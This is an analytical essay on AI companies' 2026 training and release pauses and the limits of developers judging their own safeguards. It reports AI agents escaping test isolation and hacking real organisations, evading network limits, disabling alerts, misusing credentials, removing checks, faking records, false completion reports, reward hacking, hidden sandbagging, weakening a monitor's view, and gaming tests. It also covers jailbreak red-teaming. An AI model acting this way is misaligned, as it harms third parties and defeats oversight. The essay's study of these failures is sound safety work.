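OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work several times in 2026, usually for a few weeks. How much credit a halt deserves depends on whether the company had published the condition for halting beforehand, who decided to stop, what had to happen before work could resume, and whether anyone showed that it had happened. It also depends on what the company had promised, and Anthropic had changed its promises by then.

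### Changes to Anthropic's policy

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its level 4 by the time it reached level 3. It reached level 3 in May 2025, when it applied level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. By then its policy described abilities that would require level 4, such as substantially helping a moderately resourced state to develop weapons, but Anthropic had postponed defining the level 4 safeguards until a later update. The delay did no immediate harm because Anthropic had ruled out that Opus 4 needed those safeguards. But if its next model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to stop without having written down what would allow it to resume.

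About a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. Version 2.2 of its policy excluded sophisticated insiders, including employees recruited by a foreign state, from the threats the standard covers. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, since it is very hard to stop a skilled engineer who works with the weights every day. But because Anthropic made the change just before the release, readers can't tell whether it would have met the old standard.

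The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, in version 3.0 of its policy. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* gives the company's reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped frame conditional pauses in 2023, said that the old commitments created pressure to understate what models could do in internal risk assessments, without much benefit for safety. This is plausible, because if a high rating means a pause, the people who assign the ratings have a reason to keep them low. Dropping the pause removes that pressure, but letting people who would not lose money during a pause assign the ratings would remove it too.

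Karnofsky also thought the old goals were so ambitious that they were hard to achieve. He compared them to a five-kilometre run, which he finishes faster when he tries for a personal record than when he tries for a world record. The comparison suits a company trying to make its safeguards as good as it can, but it suits a pause less well, because the pause was for cases in which even the company's best safeguards are not good enough.

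Anthropic's other reason was that withholding its own models does not make the world much safer if competitors release dangerous ones anyway. It said it would still keep the original commitments whenever it had a substantial lead over its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a substantial lead, the original commitments will almost never apply.

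Amodei has since made a broader promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely now, or why he would notice if that stopped being true. Because the promise depends on what Anthropic believes, nobody outside the company can tell whether the condition for stopping has been met.

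### Clauses about competitors

Before 2026, Anthropic had already reserved the right, under version 2.2, to lower its required safeguards if another company passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI reserves a similar right, on the strict terms described earlier, and Google reserves one for its security safeguards.

These clauses all rest on the argument from marginal risk. Suppose 100 people a year want help with a cyberattack, and a rival's unprotected model gives each of them a 1% chance of success, so one succeeds on average. If OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's, removing its filters doesn't change that number. If OpenAI's model would give each attacker a 3% chance, removing the filters triples it. The argument therefore works only for a company whose model is no more capable than its rival's. To use it, the company has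 to find out how capable the rival's model is.

The clauses could also start a chain in which each company justifies lowering its safeguards by citing the company before it. OpenAI's terms partly prevent this by requiring it to remain more protective than the rival it cites. If every company followed the same rule, two of them could not take turns lowering their safeguards, because the one with weaker safeguards could not cite the other. But the others would still lower their safeguards towards the level of the least protective company.

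As Transformer describes it, Anthropic's exception depends on the size of its lead, not the quality of its rivals' safeguards, so a careful competitor close behind would release Anthropic from its pledge just as a reckless one would. In June 2026 Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. TechTrenches said Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. That may be too cynical, since an agreement among all the leading companies is possible, though any one of them could block it.

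### Did Astra meet OpenAI's own rule?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that its safeguards were sufficient for a model at the Critical level, the highest in its framework. It did not cite its competitors to justify the release. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not contain such a standard, so OpenAI had to write the condition for resuming development when a model came close to needing it.

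On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. These controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers do not know about) in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

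OpenAI halted some, but not all, work on Astra. On 18 August, it reported that some of the model's training and evaluations met the new requirements, but that a significant number of workloads would stay on hold until engineers moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI formally rated the model as Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The rollout began two days later.

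The order of events makes it hard to say whether OpenAI followed its rule. It stopped part of the work on suspicion alone, more than three weeks before it was sure, which is stricter than waiting for proof. But it let other development continue during those weeks, and by the time it gave the rating that requires a halt, it had already decided that the condition for ending a halt was met. If "cannot rule out" should have counted as Critical, OpenAI halted only part of the work it should have; otherwise, its rule never led to a halt.

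OpenAI had strong evidence for the rating itself. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra looked for flaws in a widely used browser, supervised by experts who gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account, again within 12 hours. OpenAI applied the stricter rating despite a milder result from Irregular, a security company. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target.

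#### Safeguards against attackers

The safeguards had to address both people misusing Astra and Astra acting without permission. To counter misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests using cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Without further protection, about one jailbreak attempt in 12 would still have succeeded, so OpenAI also used classifiers, monitoring of whole conversations, and bans.

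Four private organisations tried to break this system and were told which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that unlocked forbidden help and met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which take into account how much the jailbreak weakens the model. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. Its attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and the safeguard policies. In one part of the search, running the tested model alone took computing equal to about 200,000 hours on one A100 chip. OpenAI added fixes and was still testing them at release. As with ChatGPT agent, fixing the known attacks does not show how hard it will be to find the next one.

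OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most dangerous capabilities. The public version completed only 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a flaw by using it. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, Astra completed 92%. At first, only a small group of testers could do advanced work of this kind. Organisations and individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, and individuals must verify their identity and turn on stronger account protection.

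According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that these safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI imposed them anyway, which is some evidence that it did not choose the weakest safeguards it could defend.

#### Safeguards against Astra itself

To test whether Astra would misbehave on its own, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had just rejected one of its actions. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

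Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the cheating test related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident that had inspired it. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The correction was fair, but readers who relied on the first version when the release decision was news had less reason for caution.

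Most of these results compare Astra with Sol, so they don't establish that Astra is safe enough. Astra is also better at attacks. In a test of software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one. If a model misbehaved half as often as its predecessor but succeeded ten times as often when it did, it would cause five times as much harm. These figures come from unrelated tests and are not an estimate of Astra's risk, but they illustrate why misbehaving less often than its predecessor isn't enough to make a more capable model safe.

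OpenAI's second layer was a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and listed this among the most important things to know about the launch. When testers told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In a similar test on coding tasks, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught about 2% of Astra's attempts, even with Astra's actions visible. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert underperformance reliably.

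Astra sometimes became harder to monitor without being told to. In one experiment, testers told it to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to evade the monitor. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none.

Other results were better. A monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack on the decoy. Astra also failed to hide difficult maths inside an unrelated coding task, which suggests that it still has to write down complicated plans. But the UK AI Security Institute found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under four minutes for Sol. The Institute warned that this ability could help Astra evade monitoring, though it had limited time, did not test whether Astra does so, and made no claim about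 how easy the model is to monitor overall.

The monitor also has two practical gaps, both of which OpenAI acknowledged. It runs alongside the model, so Astra can do harm before the monitor intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause some requests from software developers, because those requests have no persistent conversation to track. OpenAI relied mainly on Astra's alignment, with the monitor as a backup, although alignment is the property researchers can test least reliably.

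OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They had a fuller internal report, which the system card summarizes publicly. The public evidence shows that OpenAI had made large improvements and had disclosed some results that weakened its case. It does not show that the safeguards met a Critical standard, meaning a published level that they could have failed to reach.

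### OpenAI's other stops in August and September

The restrictions on Astra overlapped with pauses that OpenAI had begun after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited version of these abilities fairly quickly, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time.

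OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During that time it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. OpenAI paused because the incident had persuaded it that its existing controls were inadequate, although no capability threshold required it to stop.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until it had validated its safeguards and had more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August because, according to *Path to Astra*, it had put new safety and security requirements in place. New requirements do not show that the models are better aligned. OpenAI may well have shown this too, since it published favourable results for Astra a few days later, but it did not say which results had justified the restart. It also kept some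 smaller experimental runs on hold.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. The pause covered other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI can check. It is unclear when the pause ended or what evidence OpenAI based that decision on.

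By the end of the month, OpenAI had also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. This is the clearest case in which OpenAI gave up a product because a finished model did not behave well enough. The halt came less than a month after OpenAI called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, so developers cannot count on each version behaving better than the last.

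### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay was to the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced as too dangerous to make public, mainly because of its skill at cyberattacks. Two months later it released a version with more safeguards under the name Fable, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. TechTrenches reports that Amodei later dated the delay from February to June and wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of it. Marketing would not have required Anthropic to keep a finished product from most customers for months, though Stratechery expresses some sympathy for cynics who see such warnings as marketing.

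This case also fits Anthropic's revised policy better than its critics might expect. Anthropic believed it was several months ahead and held the model back. The case does not show what Anthropic would have done if a rival had been about to release an equally capable model.

In August, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) compared this with OpenAI's pauses. Both companies paused after an incident exposed a weakness.

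In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced three measures of this kind at Anthropic. The most prominent was to delay the company's next pretraining run from November to January, and he said that no incident had prompted it.

For that run, Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it met at the time. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and had set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal. These figures show a serious effort, but not how close Anthropic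 is to the new standard, because the number of problems fixed is weak evidence of how many remain or how serious they are.

The delay will last at least six weeks. That is about half of Anthropic's lead if the nearest rival is three months behind, although smaller-scale research continues during the delay and may recover some of the lost time. Resuming depends on whether Amodei is satisfied with the progress, since he has said he could extend the delay if he is not by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

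TechTrenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The prospectus described a delay of more than a month to protect a new model's weights from theft, and listed it among the risks to investors. A month later, Amodei presented the same decision as an example of responsible conduct, which is compatible with the description in the prospectus.

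Anthropic also delayed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the delays to internal and commercial launches as costly. The company was still releasing other models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A hold on releases is a little easier to observe than a postponed training run, because customers can notice when a product does not appear.

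The third measure was a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build later ones. Security and alignment work is exempt, so what the wait covers depends on how Anthropic classifies its projects. For example, a better way to detect errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer and also help engineers train a more capable one. The wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei suggested for a law. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and Anthropic can end it.

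### Stops required by rules and stops by choice

The table counts the overlapping stops in August separately, because they had different triggers or conditions for resuming.

| Stop in 2026 | Did the company publish the trigger beforehand? | Who decided | What had to happen before work resumed | Did anyone show that it had happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, to June | Apparently not | Anthropic | Safeguards good enough for a public version | Partly, in the Fable 5 system card |
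| OpenAI's two-week training pause, by August | No, it followed an incident | OpenAI | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI described the changes |
| OpenAI pauses some Astra work, from 7 August | Yes, in its framework | OpenAI | Controls that OpenAI specified during the pause | Partly, in the Astra reports |
| OpenAI holds its largest training run, to 28 August | Not for this run | OpenAI | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI said that new requirements were in place |
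| Anthropic pauses some training environments, August | No, it followed incidents | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September | No, it followed an incident | OpenAI | Confidence in additional safeguards | Unclear |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No specific trigger | OpenAI | Better control of unauthorised behaviour | Not when it announced the halt |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | No, it raised its standard first | Anthropic | Enough progress on security and alignment | Not yet |
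| Anthropic holds some general releases, November | No specific trigger | Anthropic | Better detection and prevention of misuse | Not yet |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, from November | Yes, for later models | Anthropic | 14 days | Easy to show, but only Anthropic has the dates |

Only the restrictions on Astra clearly came from a capability threshold that a company had published before the danger appeared. Even then, OpenAI wrote the condition for resuming while the stop was under way. The 14-day wait is a rule for later models, but it doesn't test their safeguards. The other eight stops were mostly discretionary. In every case, the company that stopped also decided when to resume.

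The companies may be more careful than their written promises require. OpenAI treated an attack by its own agents as a reason to stop training without relying on a threshold, and Anthropic delayed pretraining several months after dropping its pledge to pause. Rules written in 2025 would probably have missed some of these cases, because they concentrated on what a model can do and who might misuse it, while several of the stops came after models had acted without permission. Discretion allowed the companies to respond to failures they had not predicted. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, stresses that besides delaying a run, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

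The less favourable reading is that a company stops only when stopping does it little harm. A rule is valuable mainly when the company would rather continue, and the 2026 record includes few such cases. OpenAI had practical reasons to secure its systems after the Hugging Face attack, whatever it had promised. Anthropic's delay did not noticeably upset its investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, though TechTrenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

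The record also leaves out decisions not to stop. If a company considered ten halts and rejected seven, outsiders would usually see only the three it announced. The number of recorded stops is therefore better evidence of whether companies ever stop than of how reliably they do so when their safeguards fall short.

The favourable reading is accurate for short stops. Both companies have given up weeks of work on important models, and Anthropic gave up months of Mythos sales while it believed it was ahead. Neither has yet kept a stop in place for months after a competitor overtook it. Anthropic could have to decide whether to do that in January, if its security and alignment work is behind schedule and a rival has released a better model.

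## What are the weaknesses of a developer judging its own safeguards?

If Anthropic restarts its pretraining in January, it will be because its own leaders are satisfied with its safeguards. OpenAI ended its pauses in the same way. Such a judgment can be wrong even if everyone is honest. The company benefits from concluding that its safeguards are sufficient, chooses which evidence to collect, and often has no fixed standard to compare that evidence with. The evidence may also rest on an unchecked assumption or describe a model that the company has since replaced.

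### The company gains from a favourable verdict

Releasing a model brings in revenue, while a delay costs money and may let a rival get ahead. These incentives can distort a company's decision even when it estimates the risk correctly. Suppose a release would earn a company $5 billion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safeguards fail and cause $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release would be expected to do more harm than good unless customers benefit enormously. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, and it would still expect to profit from the release.

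There is little direct evidence that money has changed a particular verdict, partly because companies keep these discussions private. Holden Karnofsky came closest to confirming it when he said Anthropic's old pause commitments created pressure to understate what its models could do.

Other high-risk industries deal with this problem by separating the people who assess risks from the people who decide. Stelling and colleagues found little such separation in the twelve frameworks they assessed. Seven did not mention internal audit. Only Anthropic's described a senior risk officer in detail, and it was unclear whether that officer was supposed to challenge decisions or make them. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

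A company also has reason to be strict, because a disaster traced to its model could ruin it. OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating even though one outside tester had reported milder results. The incentive to be strict is strongest for harms that appear quickly and can be clearly traced to one company. It is weaker if a weapons project takes years and uses several companies' models, because no single company would expect to take all of the blame.

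### The company chooses the evidence

Developers first choose which dangers to consider. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve frameworks no marks for looking for unknown risks, and gave the other three at most 10%. Most frameworks covered two to four kinds of danger without explaining why they left out others. An expert who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 also criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities".

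The company then chooses the tests. By June 2026, none of the nine companies in the institute's index had run a trial with people to measure how much its current flagship model could help them cause harm, although Anthropic and OpenAI had run such trials on earlier models.

Two reasonable tests can also give very different results. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did this 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which the same model cheated about 30% of the time. Both figures could be accurate, because the benchmarks present different opportunities to cheat. Neither comes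 from Anthropic, but a developer that had both results could truthfully publish either one.

A developer that publishes only its best result is much more likely to mislead readers. Suppose a model's safeguards are inadequate, and each of ten independent tests has a 10% chance of missing this. Publishing a single test chosen in advance would mislead readers 10% of the time. A developer that runs all ten would have at least one misleading result to publish about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Readers can rule out such selection only if they know every test the developer ran.

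There is better evidence about what companies choose to publish. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had satisfied them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

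All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. OpenAI scored high overall but did not meet the indicator for reporting its model's limitations. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept its promise without saying so, and the White House had set up no way to check.

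Companies can reply that describing their security in detail would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that each security indicator had been satisfied by at least one company. Anthropic, for example, had disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats. If one company can safely disclose that much, most of the others probably can too.

Companies may also be disclosing less than they used to. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers added indicators and companies between those years, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less.

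### Without a pass mark, any result can be called sufficient

Even if a company published everything, readers could not tell whether its safeguards had passed a test unless the company had set a pass mark beforehand. Suppose a red team breaks a model's safeguards after 40 hours. It would be accurate for the company to report that only experts could break them and that this took a full working week, and equally accurate for a critic to report that the safeguards lasted one working week.

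Stelling and colleagues looked for such pass marks when they scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One criterion was a measurable standard for misuse safeguards, such as jailbreaks succeeding less than 1% of the time. No company scored above 10% on it, though Meta had not yet published its example scores. No company stated the level of risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions such as pausing development.

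xAI's framework shows how this can work in practice. A draft from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. In August it published the final framework, without those thresholds. The company may have learned that they were badly chosen, or it may have wanted to avoid failing them, and outsiders can't tell which. Google also made its wording less exact that year. One version of its framework gave a doubling in the speed of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and the next referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress.

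Two researchers on Wang and colleagues' team independently scored every company on each indicator, and they disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores. Wang and colleagues named ambiguity in the commitments as a core reason. If careful readers with no commercial stake disagreed this often, a company that wants to conclude it kept its promise will find it easy to read the same words favourably.

A company can also rewrite a clear promise. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

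The three studies give different impressions of the same companies.

| Study | What it scored | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 frameworks, on 65 criteria | Anthropic, 34% | Median of 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | The practices of nine companies, on 37 indicators | Anthropic, C+ | Z.ai, D− | Mistral, F |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept their 2023 promises | OpenAI, 83% | Average of 53% | Apple, 13% |

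OpenAI got 33%, a C and 83% in three assessments, and most of the difference comes from their standards. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company did other things that contradicted them, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies with industries that have managed risk for decades. The seven experts on the institute's panel could weigh the indicators as they liked. They graded preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities most harshly, giving no company more than a D+.

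The graders have interests too. Stelling and her co-authors did the work at SaferAI, which had helped G42, the third-placed company, write its framework. They disclosed this. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, so a company that disagrees with the call loses credit. More importantly, none of the three studies tested whether any safeguard works. The institute says it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

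The best argument for vague wording is still that a number chosen too early may be wrong. Stelling and colleagues agree that flexible wording suits a document a company uses to learn, though it works poorly for public accountability.

The results also suggest that ignorance explains only some of the gaps. A company that copied the best provision from each of its rivals would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, which includes audits and risk officers, against a median of 20%, but only 39% on analysing risk and setting thresholds. Companies may not yet know how to write good thresholds, but that does not explain why so few have internal auditors.

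### A sincere report can be wrong

A company can choose its tests fairly, set a pass mark in advance and still be wrong, because every test relies on the testers' assumptions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that they had been testing models in environments less isolated than they thought.

OpenAI was testing hacking skills with about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and believed it had isolated them. METR investigated independently and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

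The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. Only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, did OpenAI find that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during one of its tests. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had misconfigured. It found the errors by reviewing its evaluation runs. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April. When Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5 in June, it apparently did not know that one of its models had already escaped a test, although its own records contained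 evidence that nobody had looked for.

The errors matter beyond the break-ins themselves because companies test dangerous abilities on the assumption that the test environment will hold. A claim that safeguards are sufficient usually rests on many such assumptions. If it needs ten, and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. A false assumption does not necessarily lead to disaster, since another safeguard may prevent the harm, but the company's published argument no longer holds.

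Some assumptions are hard even to notice. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had interpreted the instruction as applying to the monitoring system's notifications. A test of whether the monitor recognises bad behaviour would not have revealed that an ordinary request could lead the agent to turn off the alerts.

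An outside auditor could have made the same mistakes. One who checked the hacking scores but accepted each company's description of its test environment would have approved both tests. More time would help, but Bengio and colleagues say that developers build and release models so quickly that it is hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions.

### Using the company's models to grade its evidence

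Companies increasingly use their own AI models to examine the evidence, because people cannot read all of it. For example, Claude searched 886 everyday uses at Anthropic and found 16 false reports that work had been finished or checked.

The true total is about 20 if Claude catches four in five such cases, and about 80 if it catches one in five. Anthropic could narrow this range by having people read some of the 870 uses in which Claude found no such problem. But if they read 300 and found none, Claude could still have missed a problem in about 1% of the 870, or around nine cases.

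A grader from the same company may also share the blind spots of the model it grades. If neither identifies a certain shortcut as dishonest, the grader will approve work that uses it. Adding graders from other companies would reduce this problem, though models trained on similar text may still share some blind spots.

AI graders are more convincing when they find a problem, because people can check each finding. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power and has them search for bad behaviour by its models. Infobae reports that the agents caught models using credentials that belonged to others, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and inventing records without telling the user. But РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* explains that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources,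 and do not show how often the problems occur in real use.

### Findings go out of date

Even a correct judgment applies only to one model at one time. Attackers keep learning after a release, and Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. Developers also update their models. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by the time Anthropic listed on the stock market.

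A safeguard that works well on one model can fail on its successor. The monitor worked well when it read Sol's reasoning but failed when it read Astra's. If OpenAI had reused its finding about Sol, it would have claimed that a very weak safeguard was strong. It avoided this by running the test again on Astra.

Retesting works only if the test still measures the same thing, which is doubtful if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Infobae reports that OpenAI has said this ability, called evaluation awareness, grows with each generation of its models. More capable models are better at noticing invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that seem deliberately placed, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next.

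Chinese models are also learning to detect safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a research lab, found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

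Models may behave well in tests and badly afterwards. A small experiment by peralice found a pattern of this kind in Claude Fable 5.2. In a test environment that tempted it to cheat, the model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. A developer whose test was this easy to recognize as a test would have seen about a fifth of the cheating.

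The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. Anthropic had released that model only about two months earlier, so a finding that test awareness made little difference would have become outdated almost immediately. The experiment took a couple of days, and this comparison used only one environment. Its author calls the results very tentative.

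A larger study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found the opposite pattern. It compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Infobae describes one test of whether a model heeds warnings it comes across while working. The researchers matched this test with anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in the Codex records, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

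The explanation seems to be that the models misidentified the purpose of the test. In 57% to 84% of the test cases, they wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about heeding warnings, but only 23% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick.

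Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the evaluation's correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. The comparison between tests and real use is only approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample. But the two studies suggest that a developer cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming its models are always somewhat worse than they look, because the error can go in either direction and can differ between models.

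### What the developer is best placed to know

Outsiders could not have done the Codex comparison without OpenAI's help, because they don't have the records. The people who trained a model also know which behaviour they rewarded, which problems appeared and which fixes they tried. An outside judge with a few weeks of access has to learn all of this from them. Developers should therefore produce much of the evidence, even if someone else judges the safeguards.

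Developers also have good reasons to keep some information about their safeguards private. Knowing the exact rules of a weapons filter would help someone get around it, and a company may hold information that a government or another company shared in confidence. Secrecy is much easier to justify for details that an attacker could use than for the number of tests, their dates or who approved the results.

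Developers have also reported facts that embarrassed them. Anthropic searched its own records and announced that its models had broken into three organisations. OpenAI reported that its flagship model had become harder to monitor, and published a study suggesting that its own safety tests were poor predictors of how its models behave in real use. A company interested only in looking safe would have withheld some of this. The disclosures are good evidence that both companies take the work seriously, but readers still do not know what else the companies found.

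### What better reporting could fix

Vagueness is the easiest weakness to fix, because a company can publish its pass mark before testing and explain any later change. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pause pledge, so critics could argue with its reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done within about six months of making a commitment.

A company could also reduce selective reporting by registering its planned tests in advance and then listing all the tests it ran, including those it abandoned. It could describe a result in general terms where the details would help attackers. This would show readers what the company had tested for, but it would not reveal dangers that nobody had thought of.

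A report can go out of date, so each one could name the exact model it covers and give an expiry date. If an AI model did the grading, the company could publish how often people who checked the grades found mistakes.

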